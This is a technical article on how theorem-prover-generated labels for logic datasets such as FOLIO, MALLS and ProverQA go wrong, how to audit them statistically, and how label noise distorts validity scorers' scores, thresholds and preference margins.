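# Training argument-validity scorers on wrong labels: what they learn and how to repair them

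## How an argument can carry a label that is wrong for its text

A validity scorer is a machine-learning model that reads an argument in ordinary language and outputs how likely it is to be valid. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid even though its first premise is false, so a good scorer should rate it highly. Developers can use a scorer to grade other models' reasoning, filter training text, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that score well.

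Training a scorer takes thousands of arguments labeled "valid" or "invalid", and few people can supply those labels reliably. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, asked people to judge conclusions from their dataset of logic problems. Computer science students who knew formal logic were right about 96% of the time, compared with about 62% for high school and community college students. Many dataset builders therefore take their labels from a theorem prover, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from its premises. But the prover checks a formula rather than the sentence the scorer reads, so the label may be wrong for the sentence if the two differ in meaning.

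No published study seems to have trained the same scorer, with equal budgets, on clean labels and on labels with this kind of error. The evidence on how the errors arise is more direct, though most of it concerns datasets and translations, not trained scorers.

### Three forms of scorer

The simplest scorer is a classifier of whole arguments. It outputs a probability p that the argument is valid, and training minimizes −log p on valid examples and −log(1 − p) on invalid ones. Schoelkopf and colleagues built something close to this by adding a small classification layer to the language models BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa-large reached 62.1% accuracy, against 38.5% for always guessing the most common label. Their models chose among three labels: True (the premises entail the conclusion), False (the premises entail its negation) and Unknown (neither). Only True corresponds to "valid", so a two-way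 scorer has to count both False and Unknown as invalid.

A preference model learns from pairs. Each pair holds a valid argument x⁺ and an invalid one x⁻, and the model gives each argument a score r. Training fits a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(x⁺ ranks above x⁻) = exp r(x⁺) / (exp r(x⁺) + exp r(x⁻)) = σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

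Equal scores give a probability P of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimizes −log P, which pushes the two scores apart. Because P depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 does not by itself mean "probably valid".

A step-level scorer judges each step of a proof. A step is valid when the premises and earlier steps it relies on entail its conclusion. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) ran this test on P-FOLIO, a collection of human-written proofs for FOLIO problems, but they trained no scorer on the results. Of 230 steps that did not follow from the premises the writer had cited, 191 did follow from the problem's full set of premises, so a step's label depends on which premises the test lets it use.

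### From formula to label

A set of premises entails a conclusion when every interpretation that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. To test this, a prover adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false.

*Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ProverGen, a good example of how builders turn such verdicts into labels for text. Apart from writing a background story for each problem, the system works as follows.

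1. A program generates formulas. It starts from the conclusion, fixes its truth value, and samples a rule that could support it, such as (f1 ∧ f2) → f3, "if f1 and f2, then f3".
2. The prover, Prover9, computes the truth values that f1 and f2 need. The program then finds support for those facts in the same way until the chain of reasoning is long enough, and adds some irrelevant facts and rules as distractions.
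3. A language model picks meanings for the placeholders and writes each formula as a sentence. This is verbalization; the opposite direction, from sentence to formula, is formalization.
4. The builder attaches the formulas' verdict to the sentences.

The third step is the weak point. Qi and colleagues automatically check that every name and predicate in the formula also appears in the sentence, but a sentence can pass that check and still connect its parts the wrong way round. The problem gets worse as formulas grow. *FOL2NS* (2026), which presents a model for turning formulas into sentences, reports that complicated formulas often come out as simplified statements, with an exclusive "or" (one or the other, not both) reduced to parallel clauses.

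Builders can also use fixed templates, such as "Every A is B", which keep the logic intact if their author got them right but make the text monotonous. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the sentences and a language model to translate them back into formulas, and regenerates the text until a prover's verdict on the new formulas matches the original label. That should catch many errors, but if the translator misreads a phrase in the same way that the writer miswrote it, the error goes undetected. *FOL-Traces* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) avoids the problem by filling formulas with readable predicates like Sunny(x) and leaving them as formulas, so a model trained on that data gets no practice with ordinary prose.

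### The alarm and the door

Let A stand for "the alarm sounds" and B for "the door is locked". The program generates A → B, so that whenever the alarm sounds, the door is locked. The verbalizer writes:

"The alarm sounds if the door is locked."

In English the clause after "if" gives the condition, so this sentence means B → A, and the verbalizer has reversed the rule. If it does so whenever it translates an arrow, it has a translation quirk, a mistake it repeats with the same pattern or phrase.

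Suppose the argument also has the premise B and the conclusion A. The prover checks whether A follows from A → B and B, finds a counterexample (a locked door and a silent alarm), and returns "invalid". But in the text given to the scorer, the premises are that the alarm sounds if the door is locked and that the door is locked. These imply that the alarm sounds, so the text is valid and its "invalid" label is a false-invalid label.

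A text can get a false-valid label if the prover correctly finds the formal argument valid but the text swaps a premise with the conclusion. For example, the prover derives B from A → B and A, where A is "the door is locked" and B is "the alarm sounds", and returns "valid". But the text reads, "The alarm sounds if the door is locked. The alarm sounds. So the door is locked." This conclusion does not follow, because smoke may have set off the alarm while the door was open.

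So a single quirk produces both errors, in the original arguments and in their negated versions. "The alarm does not sound, so the door is not locked" is valid given the sentence but invalid given the formula, while "the door is not locked, so the alarm does not sound" is valid given the formula but invalid given the sentence. A preference model trained on the original two arguments as a pair would learn to rank them in the wrong order.

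The reversal occurs in real data. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) lists it as a separate entry in a checklist for judging formalizations. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found it in MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. One sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", but its formula means that if a vacation is relaxing, it includes such scenery and activities. MALLS has no validity labels, but anyone who built arguments from that pair would get the same error as in the alarm and door example.

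The word "or" can also lead to wrong labels, and an example in Qi and colleagues' appendix seems to have a false-valid label because of it. One premise describes a dog, Buster, as "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both". The proof shows that Buster is obedient, infers that he is not playful, and then uses "playful or loving (or both)" to conclude that he is loving. The middle inference needs an exclusive "or", but "not necessarily both" allows both. Buster could be obedient and playful without being loving, so the label should be Uncertain, not True. Qi and colleagues do not discuss the case, and their manual check of 60 random problems found no translation errors.

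Most labels of this kind must still be good enough to learn from. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 generated problems, and its accuracy on three datasets from other sources rose by 5.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Average accuracy could easily rise that much even if the labels for a few phrases were consistently wrong.

### When people write the text first

FOLIO mostly works in the opposite direction. It has 487 stories, each a set of premises with several conclusions. For 304 of them, people wrote premises and conclusions inspired by a random Wikipedia article, with truth values for the conclusions and a parallel formula for each sentence. Reviewers then compared the sentences with their formulas, and an inference engine checked whether the formulas yielded the stated labels.

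In this design, the text comes first and the mistake is made in formalizing it. Suppose an annotator writes "The alarm sounds if the door is locked" and formalizes it as A → B. The mismatch is the same as before, but here the engine's verdict can be compared with a human label, and the natural repair is to correct the formula and run the engine again. A formula-first dataset has no independent label for the text, so the prover's verdict goes unchecked, and someone has to fix the mismatch by rewriting the sentence or changing the label.

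The contrast holds for only part of FOLIO. The other 183 stories began as logical templates, built by chaining syllogisms ("All M are P. All S are M."), and people then wrote sentences to fit them. Errors can enter these stories through the wording, as they do in ProverGen, though here people write it.

### Wrong, ambiguous or incomplete

A label is plainly wrong when the text has one defensible reading and the label contradicts it. When the text has several defensible readings and the label suits only some of them, a reader can disagree with the label without it being wrong. Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous when people could defend two non-equivalent formalizations of it while keeping the meanings of its predicates fixed.

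"X if P" can be ambiguous. In a definition ("an organization is non-profit if…"), readers may take "if" to mean "if and only if". Brunello and colleagues flag such sentences and, unless the context settles the meaning, use the plain reading, in which P is enough for X. The alarm sentence is hardly a definition, but its two labels are worth checking under the "if and only if" reading too.

| Argument | Label from A → B | Plain "if" | "If and only if" |
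|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked, so the alarm sounds | invalid | valid | valid |
| The alarm sounds, so the door is locked | valid | invalid | valid |

The false-invalid label is wrong on either reading. The false-valid label has a strained defense, so an auditor should be less confident that it is wrong.

"Either…or" is harder to settle. Schoelkopf and colleagues told their writers to use it only in the exclusive sense. Brunello and colleagues also default to the exclusive sense but still mark the sentence as ambiguous. A dataset needs a convention, and the scorer's users need to know which one it uses, because an argument may be valid under one convention and invalid under another.

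In the remaining case, the argument relies on an unstated assumption. One P-FOLIO proof starts from the premises that all monitors in a lab cost less than their original price and that LG34 is in the lab, and infers that LG34 costs less. Neither premise states that LG34 is a monitor. Most readers assume it is without noticing, but a strict reader calls the step invalid. The Buster proof has the same gap, because it applies a rule about dogs without citing any facts that establish that Buster is a dog. Schoelkopf and colleagues tried to close such gaps by adding premises, such as the premise that location is transitive, so that a museum in Lyon is also in France. Brunello and colleagues record the missing formula next to the example. Changing the label would be the wrong repair unless the builder has first decided what a reader may take for granted.

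### Why a wrong formula can leave the label right

A label records only whether the conclusion follows, and many mistakes in a formula do not change that. For example, the reversed alarm rule does not affect whether a conclusion about the price of bread follows. ProverGen inserts irrelevant rules on purpose, and a mistake in one of them usually does not change the answer. Redundancy can also make up for a mistake. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) points out that information missing from one formula may be implicit in another, so the set still represents the story adequately.

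Where the faulty premise does matter, logic partly predicts which labels could be wrong. Adding information to the premises never makes a valid argument invalid. So if the sentence is stronger than its formula, only "invalid" labels can be wrong, and if it is weaker, only "valid" labels can be. The rule is reversed for a mistake in the conclusion. Buster's premise is weaker than its formula, since the proof used an exclusive "or" and the sentence allows both. *LOGICPO* (2025), a work on training models to formalize text, describes the opposite mismatch, in which "either-or" sentences with an exclusive sense became formulas with an inclusive "or". The answers still came out right because the examples under review all had the label True, and a premise formula weaker than its sentence can't make that label wrong. A reversed conditional is neither stronger nor weaker than the original, so it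 can make both kinds of label wrong.

Labels can also be right by luck. The formula for one FOLIO conclusion, that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows, used a predicate that did not match the one in the premises. A solver would treat the two predicates as unrelated and return Unknown for that reason alone. Brunello and colleagues corrected the formula, and the label stayed the same.

Across the FOLIO validation data, they found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 entries but corrected only 17 labels. The low number of corrected labels makes the formulas look somewhat more reliable than they were, because FOLIO's labels did not depend on the formulas alone. When Brunello and colleagues ran a solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the published label 18% of the time.

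An example can still be harmful when its label is correct. In a sample problem that Qi and colleagues use for prompting, the rule that Paola is skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined ends with "but surprisingly, she is actually both". The worked solution treats the rule as an ordinary inclusive "or" and concludes that Paola is artistically inclined because she is not skilled in mathematics. The label True is right for the text, since the rule states that conclusion outright. But the rule also states that Paola is skilled in mathematics, while the other premises imply that she is not. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so "Paola is not artistically inclined" would count as valid too. Ansari and Liza test separately whether the premises are consistent, and do not accept a step as justified when they are not.

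## Auditing a dataset for wrong validity labels

A wrong formula can still produce the right label, so a developer can't find out how many labels are wrong by counting bad translations. Someone has to read a sample of the arguments and decide whether each conclusion follows from the text.

### Running the audit

No published audit seems to follow all of the steps below, but each one guards against a known source of error.

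1. Group the arguments by formula pattern and by label, and draw some from every group. Translation quirks go with particular patterns, and a plain random sample may contain only two or three examples of a rare one. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), which presents an automatic checker for translations into logic, all ten of the checker's wrong acceptances on one test set came from two sentence templates.
2. Hide the label and the formula. A reader who sees "invalid" will look for a reason why the argument fails, and a reader who sees A → B will tend to read the sentence that way.
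3. Have two people with training in logic judge each argument separately, from the text alone. Give them written conventions for phrases like "either…or" and for the background knowledge they may assume.
4. Let them discuss their disagreements and settle on a verdict.
5. If the verdict depends on which defensible reading they choose, mark the argument as ambiguous and count it separately.
6. Compare the verdicts with the labels and report two rates: the share of "invalid" labels that are wrong and the share of "valid" labels that are wrong. Then look at the formulas to find out what went wrong.

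FOLIO's logic-trained annotators were right about 96% of the time, which isn't accurate enough for one auditor alone. If 24 labels in a sample of 300 are wrong, an auditor with a 4% error rate would mistakenly dispute about 11 of the 276 correct labels, almost half the number of real errors. Two auditors will seldom make the same careless mistake, although both may still misjudge a hard argument.

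Good conventions make step 4 much shorter. Besides "if" and "either…or", Brunello and colleagues list four phrasings that repeatedly caused problems in FOLIO and MALLS. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean at least one pet or at least two, and FOLIO's formulas use both readings. "Can be categorized as A, B, and C" may or may not allow overlap. "The cube is red" may or may not imply there is only one cube, and "a child has a mother" may be about all children or just one. An argument from "some pets are not mammals" to "at least two pets are not mammals" is valid on one reading and invalid on the other, so an auditor should mark it as ambiguous whatever its label.

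### How many arguments to check

Suppose the auditors find 24 wrong labels in a random sample of 300. The observed rate p̂ is 8%, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the sample:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval for 24 in 300 runs from about 5.4% to 11.6%, so a dataset of 10,000 arguments would have between about 540 and 1,160 wrong labels.

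Smaller samples give much wider intervals. Ansari and Liza inspected the translations of 50 proof steps that had passed a solver's entailment test, and judged 46 of them faithful. Four errors in 50 is also 8%, but their interval for the faithful share is 81.2% to 96.8%, so the error rate could be about 3% to 19%. They sampled only steps that had passed, so their check can't show how often a bad translation made a good step fail. Similarly, an audit that samples only "valid" labels can't find valid arguments labeled "invalid".

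Reporting the two rates separately also takes more data. If 150 of the 300 arguments carry each label, and 18 of the "invalid" labels and 6 of the "valid" ones are wrong, the results would be:

| Label | Wrong | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Invalid" | 18 of 150 | 12% | 7.7% to 18.2% |
| "Valid" | 6 of 150 | 4% | 1.8% to 8.5% |

These are shares of each label, but some training methods need the rate at which truly valid arguments are labeled "invalid". The sample has 144 valid arguments labeled correctly and 18 labeled "invalid", so that rate is 18/162, or about 11%. This calculation works directly only if the sample has the same balance of labels as the dataset.

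If an audit finds no wrong labels in 30 examples of a pattern, the true error rate for that pattern could still be about 10%.

If the auditors oversample rare patterns, they have to weight each pattern's error rate by its share of the dataset when they calculate the overall rate. Suppose conditionals make up 10% of the arguments but half of the sample, and the auditors find 21 wrong labels among 150 conditionals and 3 among the other 150 arguments. The raw rate is again 24 in 300, or 8%, but the weighted rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.2%. The simple Wilson formula doesn't apply to a weighted rate. The easiest alternative is to resample repeatedly within each pattern and see how much the weighted rate varies.

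Arguments that share premises may also have correlated label errors. FOLIO stories have about three conclusions each on average, and one bad premise can make the labels of all three wrong. If m arguments share a story and their label errors have correlation ρ, then n arguments carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, a sample of 300 is equivalent to about 150 independent arguments, and the interval around 8% widens to between 4.6% and 13.5%. Sampling one conclusion per story avoids the problem.

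### What the FOLIO and MALLS audit found

Brunello and colleagues checked all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in the MALLS test set, mainly to determine whether each formula matched its sentence. They could therefore see the formulas, unlike the auditors in the procedure above.

Two reviewers, a PhD student and a research fellow, each checked half of every dataset and then cross-checked the other's half. Both had a mathematical background that included courses in logic. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, and about whether the sentence was ambiguous in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries. They settled every disagreement by discussion. They might have disagreed more often if they had reviewed the same entries independently, since it is easy to go along with a judgment someone has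 already made.

The audit included 213 control entries from the Grade Grinder Corpus (GGC), a collection of students' translations that instructors had validated with an automatic tool.

| | FOLIO | MALLS | GGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 | 213 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) | 0 |
| – faulty syntax | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| – wrong meaning | 88 | 39 | 0 |
| Ambiguous text | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) | 18 (8.5%) |
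| Ambiguous text and wrong formula | 37 | 19 | 0 |

Early versions of the abstract gave lower figures, 39% for FOLIO and 36% for MALLS, and some readers will have seen those.

The FOLIO rate overstates the share of sentences that are wrong, because 73 of the 275 entries are whole stories of about six sentences and the other 202 are single conclusions. One sentence with a wrong formula makes a whole story count as wrong. If every wrong entry contained exactly one such sentence, there would be 117 in about 640, or 18%. In FOLIO, 37 of the 49 ambiguous entries have a wrong formula, compared with 80 of the other 226. Length may also explain this difference, because a longer story has more chances to contain both an ambiguity and an error.

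That excuse doesn't apply to MALLS, since each entry is one sentence and its builders had declared the test set human-checked. The annotators' instructions seem to be a large part of the problem. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* points out that the instructions allowed either "for all" or "there exists" when the sentence had no explicit cue like "every" or "some". For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accepted a formula that means some turtle has a shell and can swim. They also treated "if…then", "and" and "if and only if" as sometimes interchangeable. Careful annotators following these instructions would approve wrong formulas, so it's worth reading a dataset's annotation guidelines before trusting a claim that it is "human-verified".

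For a validity scorer, the labels matter more than the formulas. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 FOLIO labels, or 8.4% of the 202 conclusions. They describe this as 8.4% of "the entire dataset", but only conclusions have labels, and 17 is 6.2% of the 275 entries. The Wilson interval for the 8.4% rate is 5.3% to 13.1%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some conclusions share a story.

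The solver contradicted the published label 18% of the time, which would be about 36 conclusions, twice the number of labels that needed correction. Brunello and colleagues attributed most of the contradictions to wrong formulas and a small part (2%) to unstated background knowledge. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to check an example, but replacing FOLIO's labels with the solver's answers would have introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

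People had noticed some of these faults earlier. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, presented a system in which a language model translates a problem into formulas and a prover decides the answer. Before testing it on FOLIO, they removed 22 of the 204 validation examples:

- 10 had a different number of premises and formulas.
- 8 had a label that contradicted the result of running the formulas, which they confirmed by hand.
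- 4 had formulas with unbalanced parentheses.

Only the group of 8 directly concerns labels. A program can detect all three faults without understanding any English, which probably explains why the checks found so few. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning passes every check as long as it gives the published label.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) excluded 8 FOLIO problems, 7 for contradictory premises and 1 for an incorrect label. A language model classified the problems, so the counts are less certain than those from a human audit. Still, the counts suggest that auditors should mark contradictory premises separately from incorrect labels.

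### The mistakes that recur

Solvers reject formulas with faulty syntax, but they accept a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "All rabbits have fur" translated as ∃x(Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur)). This formula means that there is something which has fur if it is a rabbit, so any object that isn't a rabbit makes it true. The formula is far weaker than the sentence, so using it as a premise can cause a valid argument to be labeled "invalid".

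Quantifiers can also come in the wrong order. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of translation into logic, discusses the sentence "Every student passed some exam", which most readers take to allow a different exam for each student. Suppose a verbalizer writes that sentence for a formula that means there is one exam that every student passed. Given that Ann and Ben are students, the formula implies that they passed an exam in common. The sentence doesn't imply this, so the text gets a false-valid label.

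Reversed conditionals are harder to spot because both directions often sound reasonable. For the MALLS sentence about relaxing vacations, the quickest test is to ask what would make it false. The sentence would be false if a trip had beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities but wasn't relaxing. The MALLS formula would still be true in that case, and would be false only if a relaxing trip lacked the scenery or the activities.

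The original formula for one FOLIO premise had both an unwanted exclusive "or" and missing information. The premise is that any young child or teenager in a certain club who wants to advance an academic career and gain educational opportunities is a student at the school. The formula had an exclusive "or" between "young child" and "teenager", so the rule didn't cover anyone who was both. Nobody is both, but a solver can't use that fact unless it is given. The formula also left out the educational opportunities, so the rule covered people who wanted only to advance their academic careers.

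The two mistakes can make different labels wrong. The exclusive "or" narrows the condition, which makes the formula weaker than the sentence, so "invalid" labels may be wrong. The omission widens the condition and makes the formula stronger, so "valid" labels may be wrong. In the Buster example, an exclusive "or" had the opposite effect because it was the whole claim, not part of a condition. To predict which labels a quirk will affect, an auditor has to check where in the formula it occurs.

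Information can also disappear inside a predicate. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, a model translated the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover couldn't derive that he was German. The same problem can occur when formulas are turned into text. If a formula contains that predicate and the verbalizer spells it out, "so Heinrich Schmidt was German" is valid in the text but invalid for the prover, which produces a false-invalid label. Compound predicates are common in MALLS, and a program can list them by length, so they're an easy place to start looking.

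### Wrong answers in the test set

Errors in test data distort the score of every model tested on it. Brunello and colleagues had three language models translate the FOLIO and MALLS sentences into formulas, then compared the results with both the datasets' original formulas and the corrected ones.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
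| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The three models score almost equally well against the original FOLIO formulas. Against the corrected formulas, Gemma is nearly 13 points ahead of the next best, so the errors had hidden a real difference between the models. Part of the gain comes from a corrected list of predicates that the models also received. These scores measure translation accuracy, and about 42% of the reference formulas were wrong. The effect would be smaller on a validity test with 8% wrong labels.

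A simple formula gives its size for a two-way scorer. Let a be the scorer's true accuracy and e the share of wrong test labels. If the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 8%, a scorer that is right 95% of the time has a measured accuracy of 87.8%, and one that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 83.6%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but the ranking is still correct.

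The ranking can fail when a scorer has learned the same quirk that produced the wrong labels. Suppose one scorer judges every text correctly and another is wrong on exactly the 8% that the quirk affects. The first will have a measured accuracy of 92%, and the second 100%. On a test set from the same pipeline as the training data, a scorer that has learned the pipeline's mistakes will therefore rank above one that is always correct. If there's only enough money to have people check one part of the data, it should be the test set.

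As models improve, bad items also make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. After the 22 exclusions, Olausson and colleagues compared GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary language with GPT-4 translating the problems for a prover. Both methods failed on 21 of the remaining 182 problems, and 16 of those 21 were ambiguous or wrongly specified. Questions that two quite different methods both get "wrong" are a good place to look for errors that a random sample missed.

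### Text that language models wrote from formulas

The audits so far mostly cover formulas written for a sentence or along with it. Few cover datasets whose text was translated from formulas, although a validity scorer is most likely to get its labels from such data. Of the seven main datasets in the survey by Brunello and colleagues, only ProverQA, built with the ProverGen system, is of this kind. No published audit of such data appears to report false-invalid and false-valid rates separately.

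The closest check is in *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,100 logic puzzles. A program generates a formula of many short "or" clauses, GPT-4o turns each clause into a condition in a story, and the label records whether all the conditions can hold together. A prover solves almost the same problem when it tests an argument for validity. GPT-4o then compares the conditions with the formula. A model also translates the conditions back into a formula for a solver, and *SATBench* drops any puzzle that fails either check.

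Wei and colleagues then checked 100 examples by hand and found 97% of the clause translations correct. One of the wrong translations involved an "if-then". If this means 3 faulty puzzles in 100, the Wilson interval for the error rate is 1.0% to 8.5%. This is encouraging, but it covers only puzzles that had already passed two filters, and a wrong translation won't always change the label.

The figure also depends on the convention for reading "either…or". SATBench translates a sample clause that allows both options to be true as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". Under FOLIO's rule that "either…or" is exclusive, this is a mistranslation. It would make the conditions stricter than the formula, so some puzzles labeled "satisfiable" might have no solution.

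Other checks are smaller or less specific. *LogicGraph* (2026) had four graduate students with a background in formal logic assess the logical validity and language quality of its model-written problems. Qi and colleagues found no errors in 60 ProverGen problems, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of 5%.

Having a language model do the audit would be much cheaper, but some model judges approve nearly everything. *FOL-Proof* tested judges from the Mistral and Phi families on model-written translations from sentences to formulas. The Mistral and Phi judges accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of the correct translations, respectively, but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. At the same rates, the Mistral judge would flag about 7 arguments in the sample of 300 with 24 errors, and only 1 of those 7 would be a real error. Stricter checks that translated the formulas back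 into sentences and compared them with the originals rejected almost everything. Brunello and colleagues had better results with stronger models, which they used to decide what people should review first.

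## How wrong labels change scores, thresholds and calibration

An audit gives the error rates ρv, the share of valid arguments labeled "invalid", and ρi, the share of invalid arguments labeled "valid". From these rates, a developer can work out what a scorer will output if it fits its labels perfectly. The mathematics holds for any classifier with two labels, including validity scorers, but the experiments below all used other kinds of classifier.

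### What a perfectly fitted scorer outputs

For a group of texts that the scorer can't tell apart, let η be the share that are valid. Each argument is either valid or invalid, so η would always be 0 or 1 for a scorer that picked up every relevant detail. Real scorers miss details, so η is often between 0 and 1.

Suppose a share q of the group carries the label "valid" and the scorer gives every text in it the score p. Its average training loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. The scorer therefore learns how often such texts are *labeled* valid. Valid texts keep that label with probability 1 − ρv, and invalid texts get it by mistake with probability ρi, so

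learned score = (1 − ρv)η + ρi(1 − η) = ρi + (1 − ρv − ρi)η

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied the simplest case, in which every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allowed the two classes to have different error rates and used those rates to correct the training loss. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) let the rates vary from one example to the next.

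The table shows the learned score for uniform noise of 10% and for a class-dependent case with ρv = 0.30 and ρi = 0.02.

| True probability η | Uniform, 10% | ρv = 0.30, ρi = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

### Constant error rates keep the order

Uniform label noise moves scores toward 0.5 but keeps their order. A text that is more likely valid than not still scores above 0.5, so in the ideal case the noise doesn't affect a developer who only needs a yes-or-no verdict.

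Label noise does move thresholds other than 0.5. Menon and colleagues show that with an error rate ρ, a true probability of t corresponds to a learned score of t + ρ(1 − 2t). At 10% noise, a developer who wants arguments with at least a 90% chance of being valid needs a threshold of 0.82. A threshold above 0.9 would reject everything, because no text can score higher than 0.9.

Class-dependent noise also keeps arguments in the same order, as long as ρv and ρi add up to less than 1, but it moves the 0.5 threshold. In the right-hand column, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − 0.02)/0.68, or about 0.71. Arguments with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.71 are more likely valid than not, but the scorer rejects them.

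The threshold that restores the original decision is (1 + ρi − ρv)/2, which is 0.36 here. It therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates. In the audit example with 24 wrong labels in 300, ρv was about 11% and ρi was 6/138, or about 4%. The right threshold is then about 0.47, so leaving it at 0.5 would do little harm.

A false-invalid rate of 30% may be realistic for automatic checkers that grade answers to math problems, but no audit has reported a rate this high for validity labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for these math checkers. It cites an analysis of one math dataset in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, whereas ρv is a share of correct answers. If the checker rejected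 half of all answers and never accepted a wrong one, 38% would imply a ρv of 19/69, or about 28%. Checking a translated argument is a different task, so its rate could differ.

### Error rates that depend on the text can reverse the order

Cai and colleagues assume constant error rates but acknowledge that real error rates can depend on content. They report that some language-model judges accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A scorer trained on labels from a judge that accepts 60% of such answers would learn to give 0.6 to a clearly invalid argument that opened this way. If arguments without the phrase were labelled accurately, one with an even chance of being valid would score only 0.5.

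The formula still works for each text if ρv and ρi are that text's error rates. Menon and colleagues prove that the 0.5 threshold remains correct if each text's two rates are equal and below one half. The learned scores may still rank texts in the wrong order. In one of their examples, a text with true probability η has an error rate of η/2, so its learned score is η(1.5 − η), which rises until η reaches 0.75 and then falls. A text with a true probability of 0.95 therefore scores 0.52, while one with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.54.

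They also give two conditions that together preserve the order. Errors must be most common where η is near 0.5 and become rarer toward 0 and 1, and the difference ρv − ρi must not grow as η rises. The first condition is reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. The second is easy to overlook. Suppose the only errors are false-valid labels on 40% of the invalid texts in groups with η below 0.5. A text with η = 0.45 then scores 0.67, while a text with η = 0.6 scores 0.6.

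Translation quirks don't fit these conditions, because they depend on a phrase or formula pattern and can affect very easy arguments. Suppose the verbalizer reversed the rule in 80% of the arguments that contain a sentence like "The alarm sounds if the door is locked", and the other labels are right. "The door is locked, so the alarm sounds" is valid but is labeled "invalid" 80% of the time, so its learned score is 0.2. "The alarm sounds, so the door is locked" is invalid but scores 0.8 for the same reason. The error rates for valid and invalid arguments with this pattern add up to 1.6. Menon and colleagues assume that this sum is below 1 for every text, so their guarantees don't apply, and even the 0.5 threshold gives the wrong verdict.

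A developer could not detect this problem from the average error rates. If these arguments make up 5% of the dataset and the rest have correct labels, only 4% of all labels are wrong. A developer who put ρv = ρi = 0.04 into the formula would expect scores to fall between 0.04 and 0.96 and to rank the arguments correctly. This is the main reason to estimate error rates separately for each pattern.

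### Preference models learn smaller margins

If a random 10% of its training pairs are in the wrong order, a preference model learns 0.1 + 0.8P instead of the true preference P, so 0.95 becomes 0.86. The gap between the pair's two scores is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the learned preference, so it falls from 2.94 to 1.82.

Large gaps shrink the most. At a true preference of 0.6, the gap is 0.41, and about 80% of it remains after training on the wrong labels. At a true preference of 0.99, the gap is 4.60, and less than half remains. The learned gap cannot exceed 2.20, which corresponds to a learned preference of 0.9.

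Because the shrinkage is uneven, no set of scores can fit all the noisy preferences exactly. Suppose text A should score 2.94 above B, and B 2.94 above C, which puts A 5.89 above C. After 10% of the preferences are swapped, the best-fitting gaps for the three pairs taken separately are 1.82, 1.82 and 2.17. But the gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two, which is 3.63 (calculated before rounding), so training on all three pairs gives compromise scores that fit none of them exactly.

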